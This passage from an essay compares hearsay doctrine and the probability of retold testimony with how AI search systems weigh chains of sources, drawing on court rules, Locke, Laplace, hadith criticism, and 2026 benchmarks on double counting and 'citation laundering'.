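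The court disagreed. It reasoned that the report contained raw data from a machine or algorithm, and that the federal appeals courts agree such data is not a "statement" under the rules and so cannot be hearsay. It cited *Lyngaas v. Curaden*, a 2021 appeal about fax transmission logs, which had cited a case about a taser's data report.

These precedents support the result less well than the court suggested. A fax log records that a machine sent a page at a certain time. A wind report of this kind estimates past weather from measurements and a model of how storms behave, so calling it raw data is not quite accurate. If any of the "real-world observations" were people's accounts, the report also contained human statements, and a rule that machine data is never hearsay would admit them without anyone examining them.

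internetcases also doubts that the reasoning reaches a chatbot that repackages what somebody told it. If a litigant types in a narrative and the chatbot returns a tidier version, a court would probably still treat the result as the litigant's statement. The comparison with a fax machine is useful here, because a fax machine that transmits a hearsay letter adds no hearsay and removes none. On this version of the instrument view, the factory-fire answer has three layers. The spokesperson, the reporter and the second site would still need exceptions, and the two models would need none.

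That treatment is right for the search index but wrong for the helper model, which dropped the words "so far" when it relayed the page. Nobody would catch the omission by applying the hearsay rule, so another rule would be needed. The obvious candidate is the requirement that a party authenticate machine output by showing that the process produces an accurate result. But the committee concedes in its draft note, which Furman reproduces, that the threshold for authenticity is much lower than for reliability.

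### The model as an expert

Human experts already do much of what people want from a model that reads several pages. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 703, an expert may base an opinion on inadmissible facts if experts in the field would reasonably rely on facts of that kind. A doctor can base a diagnosis partly on a nurse's notes without anyone finding a hearsay exception for each remark. The court relies on the doctor's training to judge which notes are reliable.

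The expert may use the notes but generally may not recite them to the jury. Judges call an expert who only passes on what others said a conduit for hearsay. In *United States v. Mejia* (2008), prosecutors called a police investigator as an expert on the gang MS-13, and some of what he told the jury had come from gang members in custody. A federal appeals court in New York vacated the convictions, explaining that an expert has to apply expertise to the material and that this one had partly just repeated it.

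By that standard the main model in our example is a conduit. It saw one summary and answered "12 were injured". A model that compared the article with a hospital's list, noticed that the spokesperson had counted only employees, and put the total nearer 15 would be doing something closer to what Rule 703 permits. Under the conduit limit, the simplest kind of answer is therefore the most suspect. That suits a trial, where the alternative is to call the original speaker, but a person using a search tool often wants exactly what is on the page, without added expertise. Repeating a claim becomes a problem for that person when the model presents it as its own finding.

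*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) closed a way around the limit in criminal cases. A forensic expert testified about drug tests that another analyst had run, using the absent analyst's notes and report. The state argued that the jury had heard the analyst's findings only to understand the basis of the expert's opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the findings supported the opinion only if they were true, so the state was in effect offering them as true. As Furman summarises the decision, disclosing "testimonial" hearsay to the jury in this way violates a defendant's right to confront witnesses. (Testimonial statements are, roughly, those that people make for use in a prosecution.)

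The Court's point about truth doesn't depend on the Constitution, so it applies to chatbots even though their users have no constitutional right to confront anyone and few web pages are testimonial. If a model answers "about 12" and lists three pages as the basis, the answer is no more reliable than the pages, and calling them the "basis" doesn't protect the user from their errors.

Lower courts now disagree about how much *Smith* restricts. If it restricts only what an expert tells the jury, little will change, because Rule 703 already restricts that. But most courts seem to read it as also barring an expert from relying on a testimonial report, even if the expert never mentions it to the jury. According to the agenda papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), this reading conflicts with the text of Rule 703. The committee expects the Supreme Court to settle this and has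 put off any amendment. If the stricter reading prevails, prosecutors' experts will be less free to use untested layers.

### Testing the process instead of the inputs

The expert comparison also suggests checking whether the method is reliable. Rule 702 already requires this of experts, including those who use AI to reach a conclusion, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers AI output without calling an expert. The committee worried about a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial-recognition program without knowing how it works.

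Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close that gap. In the version that *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reprints, a court could admit "machine-generated evidence" without an expert only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The evidence had to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. The rule exempted the outputs of simple scientific instruments.

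Nothing in this requires judges to ask whether each input could be admitted separately. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether the inputs are sufficient to make the output valid, but the note's example, whether the training data represents the population in the case, concerns the data as a whole. The other questions are about the system: whether anyone has validated it in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access, what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce the output. Even a system that nobody can explain might qualify if validation studies showed a low error rate.

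A developer could apply the same approach to a retrieval system by asking it a thousand questions with known answers and counting the mistakes. This would be far less work than tracing every page, and it would catch faults in the models that checking the pages would miss. Its weakness is that a retrieval system gets new inputs with every question. Suppose the system answers 98% of the test questions correctly because most of them concern subjects that hundreds of good pages cover. That result is weak evidence of how well it would handle a subject whose only source is a new page written by the person it praises. The note is right to require *similar* circumstances, but a developer would have to sort test questions by how thin or contested their sources are, as well as by topic.

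Rule 707 would also not apply to much of what premise 1 covers. It would apply only where the same evidence from a human witness would count as expert testimony, and a witness who repeats a number from a website is not giving an expert opinion. The rule would probably not cover the bare answer "12 were injured", but it could cover an estimate that a model built from several conflicting accounts.

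At the committee's meeting in May 2026, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that police use to extract data from phones. She said an extraction that only copies the phone's contents may need no expert to support it. If someone then uses an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships in those contents, the result should have to meet the tests for expert opinion. Her distinction, which came from courtroom practice, is nearly the same as the one Metropolitansky and Larson drew between non-generative and generative steps.

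The rule has made little progress. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* covers its first year. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the comment period ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. Critics argued that the rule would burden routine evidence such as surveillance footage, and that the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

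On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Members preferred a revised version that would cover "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated, require notice to the other side, and ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. They agreed that such a large revision would need a new round of public comment, but chose to hear from technologists and trial lawyers first. The Justice Department's representative thought the problem had not yet appeared in court, but Owens replied that federal defenders were already seeing such evidence. Shortly after the meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

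Rule 707 has made no visible progress since. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), the package of draft rules published in August, includes two other evidence rules but not Rule 707. The committee scheduled a symposium for October, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. American federal courts haven't settled on an answer for AI output that others could borrow.

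### Where the courtroom comparison breaks down

Even if the rule were settled, it would have been written for trials, and chatbots differ from trials in ways that support different conclusions.

The missing *oath* strengthens the case for checking only slightly, because nearly all the hearsay that courts admit is unsworn too. An oath works because people fear punishment for lying, so asking a model to swear one would be pointless. The people behind web pages could fear punishment, but they have sworn nothing.

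Nobody can cross-examine the reporter or the spokesperson, which strengthens the case for checking what they said by other means. The models can't be cross-examined either, but an engineer can test them in a way no lawyer can test a witness, by removing the second site's page from the input, running the main model again and checking whether the number 12 still appears. The inability to question models is therefore a weaker reason to treat them as suspect than it seems, at least for people with access to the system, which ordinary users and litigants often lack. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that campaigns on civil-litigation rules, asks whether AI evidence that passes the threshold for admission can be meaningfully tested at trial with no expert there to cross-examine.

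A trial also has an *opposing party* with a strong motive to find flaws in the evidence. Mr Sestras could dispute the anonymous call about the Mercedes, but the technology journalists whom Germain ranked below himself had no chance to dispute the ranking when ChatGPT repeated it. The lack of an opposing party strengthens the case for the rule and particularly weakens the English civil alternative, in which the judge's weighing depends on someone pointing out what is wrong with the evidence. A designer could have a second model argue the other side, but if it reads only the same pages, it may lack the information to object.

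The same model often decides which pages to exclude and writes the answer. In a jury trial, exclusion works because the jurors never hear the excluded statement, but a model that rejects a page still has it in its input when it writes. A judge sitting without a jury is in the same position. Legal systems accept that, but they trust judges to disregard what they have excluded. This weakens the case for telling the answering model to ignore a page, but not for having one program screen the pages so that another never receives the rejected ones.

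The difference in *purpose* weakens the case most. A trial has to end with a winner, even when the evidence is as thin as it was in *Welsh v Stokes*. A model can tell a user who asks about the fire that "one site says 12, but it gives no source", and the user can wait for tomorrow's newspaper. Excluding the page would leave that user knowing less. An agent that enters the number in the insurer's database and triggers a payment must either use the number or not, so its position is closer to a court's and it has better reason to adopt a court's strictness.

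## How retelling weakens a claim and independent sources strengthen it

Premise 2 concerns how much credibility a claim loses in retelling and gains when pages agree. Both are questions of probability, and mathematicians had worked out much of the answer by the early nineteenth century. The arithmetic supports the premise but also gives reasons to doubt that a system should vet documents one at a time.

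### A chain of retellings

John Locke argued in Book IV of *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* that testimony weakens each time it is retold. The courts of his day accepted an attested copy of a record but refused a copy of that copy, however credible its witnesses, and Locke had never heard anyone object. He reasoned that a credible man's own knowledge of a fact is good proof, another man's report of it is weaker, and a third man's account, "the hearsay of an hearsay", is weaker still. He complained that many people instead trust an opinion more because it is old and often repeated. Locke held that "no probability can rise higher than its first original", so if a claim started with one witness, hundreds of later citations add nothing to it.

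Locke gave no numbers, but the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He imagined an account of an incident passed from one witness to the next through twenty people. If each testimony has a probability of 9/10, he wrote, the incident's probability falls below 1/8. He compared the effect to looking at an object that is clear through one pane of glass but hidden by a fairly small number of panes.

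Laplace got his figure by raising 0.9 to the twentieth power, which gives 0.12. That is the probability that nobody in the chain made a mistake. The last report can still be right even if somebody did, because a second mistake can undo the first. How often this happens depends on how many ways there are to be wrong.

Take a yes-or-no claim, such as whether the factory fire started in the warehouse. Suppose each link passes on what it received with probability r, reverses it with probability 1 − r, and errs independently of the others. Let m be the probability that the latest report matches the first one. After one more link there are two ways to have a match. Either the reports matched before and the new link was faithful, or they differed before and the new link reversed the claim:

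new m = r·m + (1 − r)(1 − m)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

new m − ½ = (2r − 1)(m − ½)

So each link multiplies the chain's advantage over a coin toss by 2r − 1. Before any retelling m is 1 and the advantage is one half. After n links, therefore,

m = (1 + (2r − 1)^n) / 2

With r = 0.9 and two links, this gives (1 + 0.8²)/2 = 0.82. Both links are faithful 81% of the time, and in another 1% of cases two reversals cancel out.

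Suppose a system accepts any layer that is at least 85% reliable. Both links pass, but the chain they form falls below 85%. For a two-link chain to reach 85%, each link would need to be about 92% reliable. For a five-link chain, the length of the factory-fire chain, each would need to be nearly 97% reliable. A fixed standard for each layer therefore becomes more lenient as chains get longer, which is the weakness of Rule 805. England's section 121 at least addresses this problem with an extra test for chains. Raja's weakest-link principle would rate this chain at no more than 0.9, which is correct as an upper limit but too high as an estimate.

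Laplace solved the general case in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter of his technical treatise on probability. Someone draws one ticket from an urn of numbered tickets, and a chain of witnesses passes on the number. A witness who gets it wrong picks one of the other numbers at random. With two tickets, his solution is the formula above. With an unlimited number of tickets, a later error never restores the right number by chance, so the solution becomes the plain product from the twenty-witness example.

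| Links | Yes or no, each link 90% reliable | Very many possible answers, each link 90% reliable | Yes or no, each link 99% reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.83 |

The last column is the relevant one for software. Laplace remarked that printing and monuments slow the decay but never stop it, and the same is true of a careful copying step. Twenty links that are each 99% reliable are together about as reliable as two that are each 90% reliable, so we learn little from counting links unless we also know how reliable they are.

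The table also shows that as a chain grows longer, the probability approaches what a person would have believed with no report at all, which is one half with two possible answers and one in a hundred with a hundred tickets. A long chain becomes uninformative, but it doesn't become evidence against the claim. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a single 90% link the ratio is 9 to 1. For two links it is 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6 to 1. For twenty it is barely above 1 to 1, so a model that reads a twentieth-hand report should barely change its estimate of whether the claim is true.

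These chains are idealised. Laplace conceded that a witness is more likely to confuse tickets that look alike, that a liar may have a reason to prefer one number, and that it would be very hard to put all this into a formula. Errors in web pages often run in one direction. If every rewriter tends to drop "so far" from "12 injured so far", no later mistake will put it back, and the yes-or-no column is too optimistic.

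### Links that check

The formula describes people who only repeat what they hear. Many people in a chain of retelling do more, and someone who checks a claim before passing it on can make it stronger.

If the second site's writer had called the spokesperson before rewriting the article about the fire, the reporter's possible mishearing would matter much less, because the writer would be one step from the spokesperson instead of two. If the writer had called the hospital instead, the page would contain new evidence. Suppose the article alone favours a claim by 4.6 to 1 and the hospital's confirmation favours it by 9 to 1. If the hospital did not get its information from the spokesperson, the ratios multiply to about 41 to 1. Starting from even odds, that is a probability of nearly 98%, higher than that of any single link.

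An editor who refuses to publish doubtful stories can have a similar effect. If reporters are right 90% of the time, and the editor catches four out of five errors without blocking anything correct, then 90 of every 92 published stories are right, which is again about 98%. This is the strongest argument for vetting, since a filter that good could make a poor chain usable. But the editor needs some way to detect errors, and one who compares the story only with the reporter's notes can't catch a spokesperson's undercount.

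So a chain of sources is no better than its weakest layer when each source only repeats the one before it, as the second site's page did when its writer called nobody. To treat a source as a check on a claim, a system needs some sign that someone checked it. On a web page, that sign is often just a sentence such as "the hospital confirmed the figure", which is itself another claim to relay.

### Scholars who vetted every transmitter

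Medieval Islamic scholars applied the principle of checking every link on a large scale. Hadith are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, and each comes with an *isnad*, a list of the people who passed it on. Critics compiled biographical dictionaries of thousands of these transmitters, recording who had taught them, when and where they had lived (two people who never met could not form a link), and what other critics thought of their honesty and memory.

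To rank as sound, a report needed an unbroken chain of upright and accurate transmitters, no hidden defects, and no conflict with better-attested versions. Critics found many of these defects and conflicts by collecting the versions that different students of one teacher had passed on and looking for the student who differed from the rest. They were judging transmitters partly by comparing their reports, which requires more than one chain.

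Even Sunni hadith critics did not investigate the honesty of every narrator. They accepted that all the Prophet's Companions, the first link in every chain, were upright. American courts similarly admit a family's word-of-mouth knowledge of a relative's age.

Scholars also did not require anyone to examine the individual transmitters of a report they called *mutawatir*, meaning that so many people had transmitted it that they could not plausibly have agreed on a falsehood. They never settled how many people that took, with proposals ranging from a handful to several hundred, but they insisted that the number be large at *every* stage. The saying that actions are judged by intentions is among the most widely transmitted hadith, but Ibn al-Salah, the thirteenth-century author of a standard handbook, denied that it was *mutawatir*. Its many chains all run back through one man, Yahya ibn Said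 al-Ansari, who received it through a single line of three earlier transmitters. The many people who transmitted it after him could confirm what he had taught, but not whether he and those before him had it right.

Critics still classed the saying as sound because each of the few people in that single chain passed scrutiny. So the tradition could establish a report either by vetting every person in one chain or by finding very many chains that stay separate all the way back. Premise 2 allows for the second method, but the conclusion that a system must vet every document leaves it out.

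### When agreement counts

The exemption depends on how evidence from independent pages multiplies. Suppose a page is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false, so it favours the claim by 3 to 1. Three such independent pages together favour the claim by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1. Laplace gives the matching formula for witnesses who each tell the truth with probability p. When three of them agree, the probability that they are right is p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³), which for p = 3/4 is 27/28, or 96%. He added that this holds only if the fact was as likely as not beforehand. If the odds were 100 to 1 against the claim, the three pages would raise its probability to about 21%.

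Three copies of one page favour the claim by 3 to 1, the same as the original alone. Once the first page exists, whether anyone copies it doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so each copy is equally likely either way and contributes a ratio of 1 to 1. This is Locke's point about the hundreds of citations.

Independent chains of retelling can together provide strong support for a claim even when each chain is weak. Laplace calculated the effect of two chains ending in the same report. If each chain has two links that are each 90% reliable, each chain alone is 82% reliable, and a system with an 85% threshold would reject both. But if the chains are independent and agree on a yes-or-no claim that was initially as likely to be true as false, the probability that they are right is 95%.

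Agreement on a detail is more persuasive than agreement on a yes-or-no question. Two people who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question are bound to agree, but if there are many possible answers, they would have to hit on the same wrong one by chance. Suppose there are 101 equally likely numbers and two witnesses who are each right three times in four. Under Laplace's assumptions, the odds that a reported number is correct are 3 to 1 with one witness and 900 to 1 if both report it. But he warned that the probability is "much diminished" if two lying witnesses could hear one another. On the web, two pages that both report 12 injured are persuasive if their writers worked separately, but the figures would also match if one writer had copied the other.

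Most real sources are neither copies nor fully independent. Two news sites may send their own reporters and still rely on the same police briefing. For numerical estimates there is a standard way to discount them, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit to a 1985 article by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. Suppose k sources each make an error of the same typical size, their errors follow a bell curve, and any two errors have correlation ρ (rho). If ρ is 0, one source's error tells us nothing about another's, and if it is 1, all the sources err together. The k sources are then worth

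k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The formula comes from averaging. The average of m independent estimates has an error variance of 1/m times that of a single estimate, while for k correlated ones the factor is [1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the result.

Suppose ten sites estimate how many people attended a march, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they all started from the same aerial photograph. Together they are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent estimates. A hundred such sites would be worth 1.98, and no number of them would be worth more than 2. Someone who wanted a better estimate would do better to look for two sites that did not use the photograph than to collect more that did.

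Checking pages one at a time can overstate the support for a claim or discard good evidence. Suppose the threshold is again 85% and the claim is initially as likely to be true as false. Three copies of a page that is 90% reliable all pass, and a reader may take them for three confirmations when there is only one. If three independent pages are each 75% reliable, they all fail, although a claim they all make would be 96% likely to be true. Avoiding either mistake requires comparing the pages, because independence is a relation between them.

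Agreement among unvetted pages strengthens a claim only if each page is at least somewhat more likely to appear when the claim is true, and if someone has established that the pages are independent. A page may fail the first condition if its writer has a strong motive to make the claim whether or not it is true. Independence is hard to establish because one company can put up ten websites under ten names. A system that relied on agreement alone would give people a reason to fake it.

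### How often an answer's sources share an origin

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a direct test for this problem. The paper starts from four imaginary answers to the same question, all of them "1945" and all correct. The first cites two independent sources. The second cites three pages with the same origin. The third ignores contrary evidence that the search found, and the fourth cites a page as support when that page contradicts it. A grader that checks only the answer gives all four full marks.

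Their test examines the question, the retrieved documents, the answer and its citations together. It applies six layers of judgment in order and stops at the first one the answer fails. That layer's number becomes the answer's score, and an answer that passes all six scores 7. The researchers applied the test to 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had already passed Yuanbao's own correctness check.

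| Layer | Question for the judge | Answers that failed here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Does the main claim cite a real, relevant document? | 23 |
| 2 | Do at least two cited sources support it? | 4 |
| 3 | Do those sources go back to at least two independent origins? | 85 |
| 4 | If the documents conflict, does the answer acknowledge it? | 32 |
| 5 | Does the answer keep the sources' qualifications or, if they conflict, state which source supports which view? | 25 |
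| 6 | Does the answer weigh the sources sensibly by authority, date and consistency? | 2 |

The remaining 85 answers passed every layer. By coincidence the same number, 33.2% of the total, failed because all their supporting citations shared one origin. If we leave out the 27 answers that never cited two supporting sources, the share rises to 37%. (The version of the test that the researchers later adopted applies the sixth layer only when sources conflict.)

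The third layer depends on what counts as an origin. For each cited page, the judge must identify where its support for the claim ultimately comes from, which the researchers call its "evidence root". Reposts, paraphrases and pages based on the same press release share a root, as do several channels of one organisation. Separate interviews or measurements count as different roots, even if they concern the same event. A page reporting that "multiple outlets" say something adds no root of its own. When the researchers instead counted each website as a separate source, nearly every answer passed, so the layer was useless.

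The figure of one third comes from a single service whose data are mainly Chinese, and Zhao and colleagues warn against extrapolating from the overall failure rate. The audit also cannot show that shared origins make answers wrong, because it included only answers that had passed as correct. It shows that a developer who scores answers for correctness and counts citations would not notice the problem.

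A single origin is sometimes enough. If a user asks when a museum opens, the museum's own page settles it, yet an answer that cites only that page would fail at the second layer. Whether sources count as independent also depends on the claim. Two reporters who quote the same spokesperson are good evidence that the spokesperson said 12 people were hurt, but they are little more than one source for how many people were actually hurt.

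A judge that has to read every answer must use little compute, so the team also trained small models. Too few real answers reach the later layers to provide enough training data. The team therefore took real questions and search results, rewrote the answers to pass or fail at a chosen layer, and planted extra documents where they needed a conflict or a second origin. At first, a crude rule based on date format, length and tidy text picked out 90.5% of the planted documents with no false alarms, so a model could have learned to recognise planted documents instead of origins. The team then disguised the documents until the rule found none.

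The resulting benchmark has 1,160 cases. A model with 4 billion parameters gave the correct score in 38% of them before training and 84% afterwards. The best untrained model tested reached 87%, but it was 80 times larger and wrote more than six times as much text per judgment. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help. GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models, fell from 53% at medium effort to 42% at high effort.

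Finally, the researchers used the small judge to train another model to write better-supported answers from fixed search results. On 512 questions scored by a separate judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model's average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers scoring 5 or more rose from 19% to 40%. Much of the improvement came from learning to cite at all, since failures at the first layer fell from 186 to 20. Failures at the third layer, for shared origins, rose from 123 to 172. This can happen because an answer has to pass the first two layers before it can fail the third. If every supporting document in the search results has the same origin, no honest answer can pass the third layer, however well it is written.

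### Why counting each source once can backfire

An obvious remedy for echoes is to tell the model to count each source once. In the second study, carried out in late October and November 2026, Shao and colleagues tested that instruction in a setting where the right answer is known exactly.

A hidden fact is either 0 or 1. Two sources each form a reading of it, and each source issues three reports of its reading. Any single report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied what they call dependence, the correlation between whether two reports from the same source are right. Errors can arise when the source reads the fact or when a report restates that reading, and dependence reflects how much of the error comes from each step. When dependence is 1, the source may misread the fact but the reports repeat its reading perfectly, so they are right or wrong together. When it is 0, the source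 always reads the fact correctly and each report errs independently. At 0.3, the source is right about 75% of the time and each report misstates the reading about 20% of the time, so a report is still right 65% of the time.

Here is what three agreeing reports from one source are worth, with a single independent report as the unit.

| Dependence | Second report adds | Third report adds | Total weight | Weight from the k/[1+(k−1)ρ] formula |
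| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 1.875 |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 1.364 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

More reports from one source help correct errors in the reporting, but not the source's own misreading. At a dependence of 0.3, the second report is worth about half as much as an independent one, and the third less than a fifth. The standard formula slightly overstates the value of additional reports in the middle rows because it assumes bell-curve errors rather than yes-or-no reports.

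For the fire, five reporters at the same press conference are much better than one if the main worry is that reporters misheard the spokesperson, but hardly better if the main worry is that the spokesperson counted only employees.

The researchers generated 2,976 cases and gave them to four models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. They told the models how the reports had been produced, including all the probabilities, and asked for the probability that the hidden fact was 1. Each model saw every case in four versions. The first, plain version listed the six reports in order of arrival, and the second grouped them by source. The third included an instruction to use only each source's earliest original report and count it once. The fourth added a note, without numbers, that copies add nothing and that the model should neither over-count nor under-count other reports from one source.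 The researchers scored each answer by its squared distance from the exact probability.

Without the instruction, all but three of the 5,952 answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the exact answer. With it, both models obeyed every time and discarded evidence they had been using correctly. When dependence was 0, this raised their average squared error from almost nothing to 0.044, equivalent to being off by about 21 percentage points. The increase shrank as dependence rose and disappeared at 1, where counting once is correct.

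The instruction is meant for models like Claude Haiku 5.5, which gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. It still made Haiku's answers worse at dependence 0 and 0.3, where discarding evidence did more harm than over-counting had. Haiku's answers improved at 0.6 and 1. GPT-6 Luna had the opposite fault, staying too close to the starting probability. It rarely followed the instruction, yet its answers at dependence 0 improved on average. A developer who ranked the four models only by how well they followed the instruction would have put them in reverse order of how much they benefited.

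Some of the harm came from the instruction to keep each source's earliest report. If a source's first report is 0 and its next two are 1, the earliest is probably wrong. The researchers calculate that taking the majority of each source's reports would do less than half as much harm at dependence 0 (0.019 against 0.045). The note without numbers harmed none of the four models by more than 0.0002, but it helped Haiku much less than the instruction did when dependence was high.

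Keeping only one page per origin is a form of exclusion, and these results show its drawback. It is right for verbatim copies, but it discards real evidence when two reporters attended the same briefing. A model that was already weighing that evidence well will do worse if instructed to ignore it.

The two best models managed this only because the prompt included figures for how strongly the reports depended on one another. In a follow-up with 998 of the cases, the researchers replaced those figures with a description in words. Opus then came within 0.001 of the fully informed answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 when they had the figures. Some loss of accuracy is expected without the numbers, but web pages give a model even less information because they don't include their correlations with one another. A model reading three accounts of the fire has to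 work out from the wording whether it has one source or three, which is closer to the LaunderBench task.

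## Whether models discount weak origins when they answer

According to premise 3, a system must exclude unvetted material because designers can't rely on models to discount it. Lawyers have long made a similar claim about jurors. Kovera, Park and Penrod (1992) write in *Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence* that the main reason for excluding hearsay is the fear that jurors cannot accurately judge the credibility of a speaker who is not in court. Critics reply that people get plenty of practice judging second-hand reports in everyday life. By about 1990 psychologists had begun to test whether jurors can judge hearsay accurately.

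### What mock jurors did with hearsay

Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos gave mock jurors several versions of a trial transcript, with strong hearsay, weak hearsay or none. According to Kovera and colleagues, the jurors rated strong hearsay as more important to their decisions than weak hearsay, but strong hearsay made them no more likely to convict than no hearsay.

In 1990, Miene, Park and Borgida presented an experiment on how jurors weigh hearsay, a question they took up again in *Juror Decision Making and the Evaluation of Hearsay Evidence* (1992). In the experiment, which Kovera and colleagues also describe, mock jurors watched a videotaped trial that included some circumstantial evidence. Some jurors also saw an eyewitness, a hearsay witness, or both. The two witnesses gave almost identical facts, yet jurors convicted less often after hearing the hearsay witness than after the eyewitness.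 Adding the hearsay witness to the circumstantial evidence did not significantly change the conviction rate. The researchers concluded that the jurors had, if anything, undervalued hearsay.

Kovera and colleagues tested whether jurors can also tell good hearsay from bad, using witnesses whose accuracy they could measure. Three graduate students watched scenes from the film *Anatomy of a Murder* in which a lawyer meets his client, and later answered questions about them on video. Six other students watched those interviews and answered the same questions second-hand a day or a week later. The researchers showed tapes of the witnesses to 162 undergraduates, who acted as mock jurors and decided whether the lawyer had invented a defence for his client. They were more sceptical of the hearsay witnesses than of the eyewitnesses, and more sensitive to differences in the quality of their testimony.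 Earlier research had found that jurors are bad at spotting an unreliable eyewitness, so jurors may be worst at judging eyewitness testimony, which courts admit most readily.

Jurors also seem to ask why they are getting second-hand evidence. In *Omission Suspicion*, Sevier reports six experiments in which jurors scrutinised a party's strategy in offering hearsay, and this substantially affected their verdicts.

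None of this supports the fear that jurors accept hearsay uncritically. If they undervalue it, excluding it makes the error worse, because excluded hearsay gets no weight. But the experiments that Kovera and colleagues describe mostly concern a single retelling, and jurors can see that the witness is repeating someone else's account. A fifth-hand claim on a web page often looks the same as a first-hand one.

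### Five pages and one guess

LaunderBench, published in November 2026, is the nearest equivalent of a mock-jury experiment for models. In one of its scenarios, a user asks when Veramoor, an invented town, was founded. The search returns five pages that all give the year 1204. The pages cite one another, and the citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini answered that the date was "widely documented", while Claude Opus 4.8 answered that it came from a single anonymous guess. Jiao and colleagues use the term "citation laundering" for the first kind of answer, which mistakes repetition of a single claim for corroboration.

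They call a report *testimony* if its source directly established the fact, and *hearsay* once someone who did not establish it passes it on. If the spokesperson counted the injured at the factory, the reporter has testimony and the second site has only hearsay. Small changes in these definitions can change how the models label claims. An earlier prompt treated anything a named person had told the source as first-hand, so the models labelled relayed claims as first-hand. The researchers initially took this for a limit on the models' ability, but later traced it to their own wording.

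The benchmark has 100 weak-origin scenarios on 20 kinds of subject, from town histories to animal lifespans. Every subject is fictional, so a model can't answer from memory. Claude Opus drafted the scenarios, a program arranged the citations, and GPT-5.5 checked that it had no prior knowledge of the subject and that the origin was weak. These checks rejected about 40% of first drafts. Ninety-six of the scenarios have a matched control, in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim. Without the controls, a model that discounted every claim would get a perfect score.

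Each model had to answer the question and state how well established the answer was. Another model then judged whether the answer presented the claim as established fact. The last two columns below come from a separate test of citation links.

| Model | Weak-origin claims called established (of 100) | Well-sourced controls called established | Link test: one origin (of 100) | Link test: two origins (of 100) |
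| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100% | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100% | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100% | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97% | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100% | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100% | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100% | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96% | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79% | 53 | 62 |
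| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92% | 0 | 50 |

The seven models that laundered often are all older or low-cost, released in 2024 or 2025. Age and price don't fully explain the laundering, because o3 also dates from 2025 and Haiku is Anthropic's low-cost model, yet neither laundered often. Outside the main panel, the low-cost gpt-5-mini laundered nothing and accepted every control, while o4-mini, in the same price tier, laundered 32 of 100. The researchers collected all these answers in June and July 2026, so even GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are older than the best models in Shao and colleagues' double-counting study.

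Among the six models with the highest laundering rates, 79% of the laundered answers went beyond omitting a caveat and appealed to agreement among several sources. In a third version of each scenario, one page carried an editor's note warning that the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source, and no model's laundering rate exceeded 4%. So these models could act on a warning, but often failed to work out for themselves that one was needed. The note's effect also depended partly on the prompt. When the researchers stopped asking about the strength of the evidence, GPT-4o-mini ignored the note in 28 of 100 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Sonnet still laundered nothing.

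Like the mock jurors, cautious models sometimes made the opposite mistake and gave evidence too little credit. Sonnet rejected a fifth of the well-sourced controls, in 13 cases because the pages had placeholder web addresses. The three Claude models accepted only 40% to 57% of the controls on 30 further scenarios written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although a plainer prompt recovered most of the loss.

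### Wording or links

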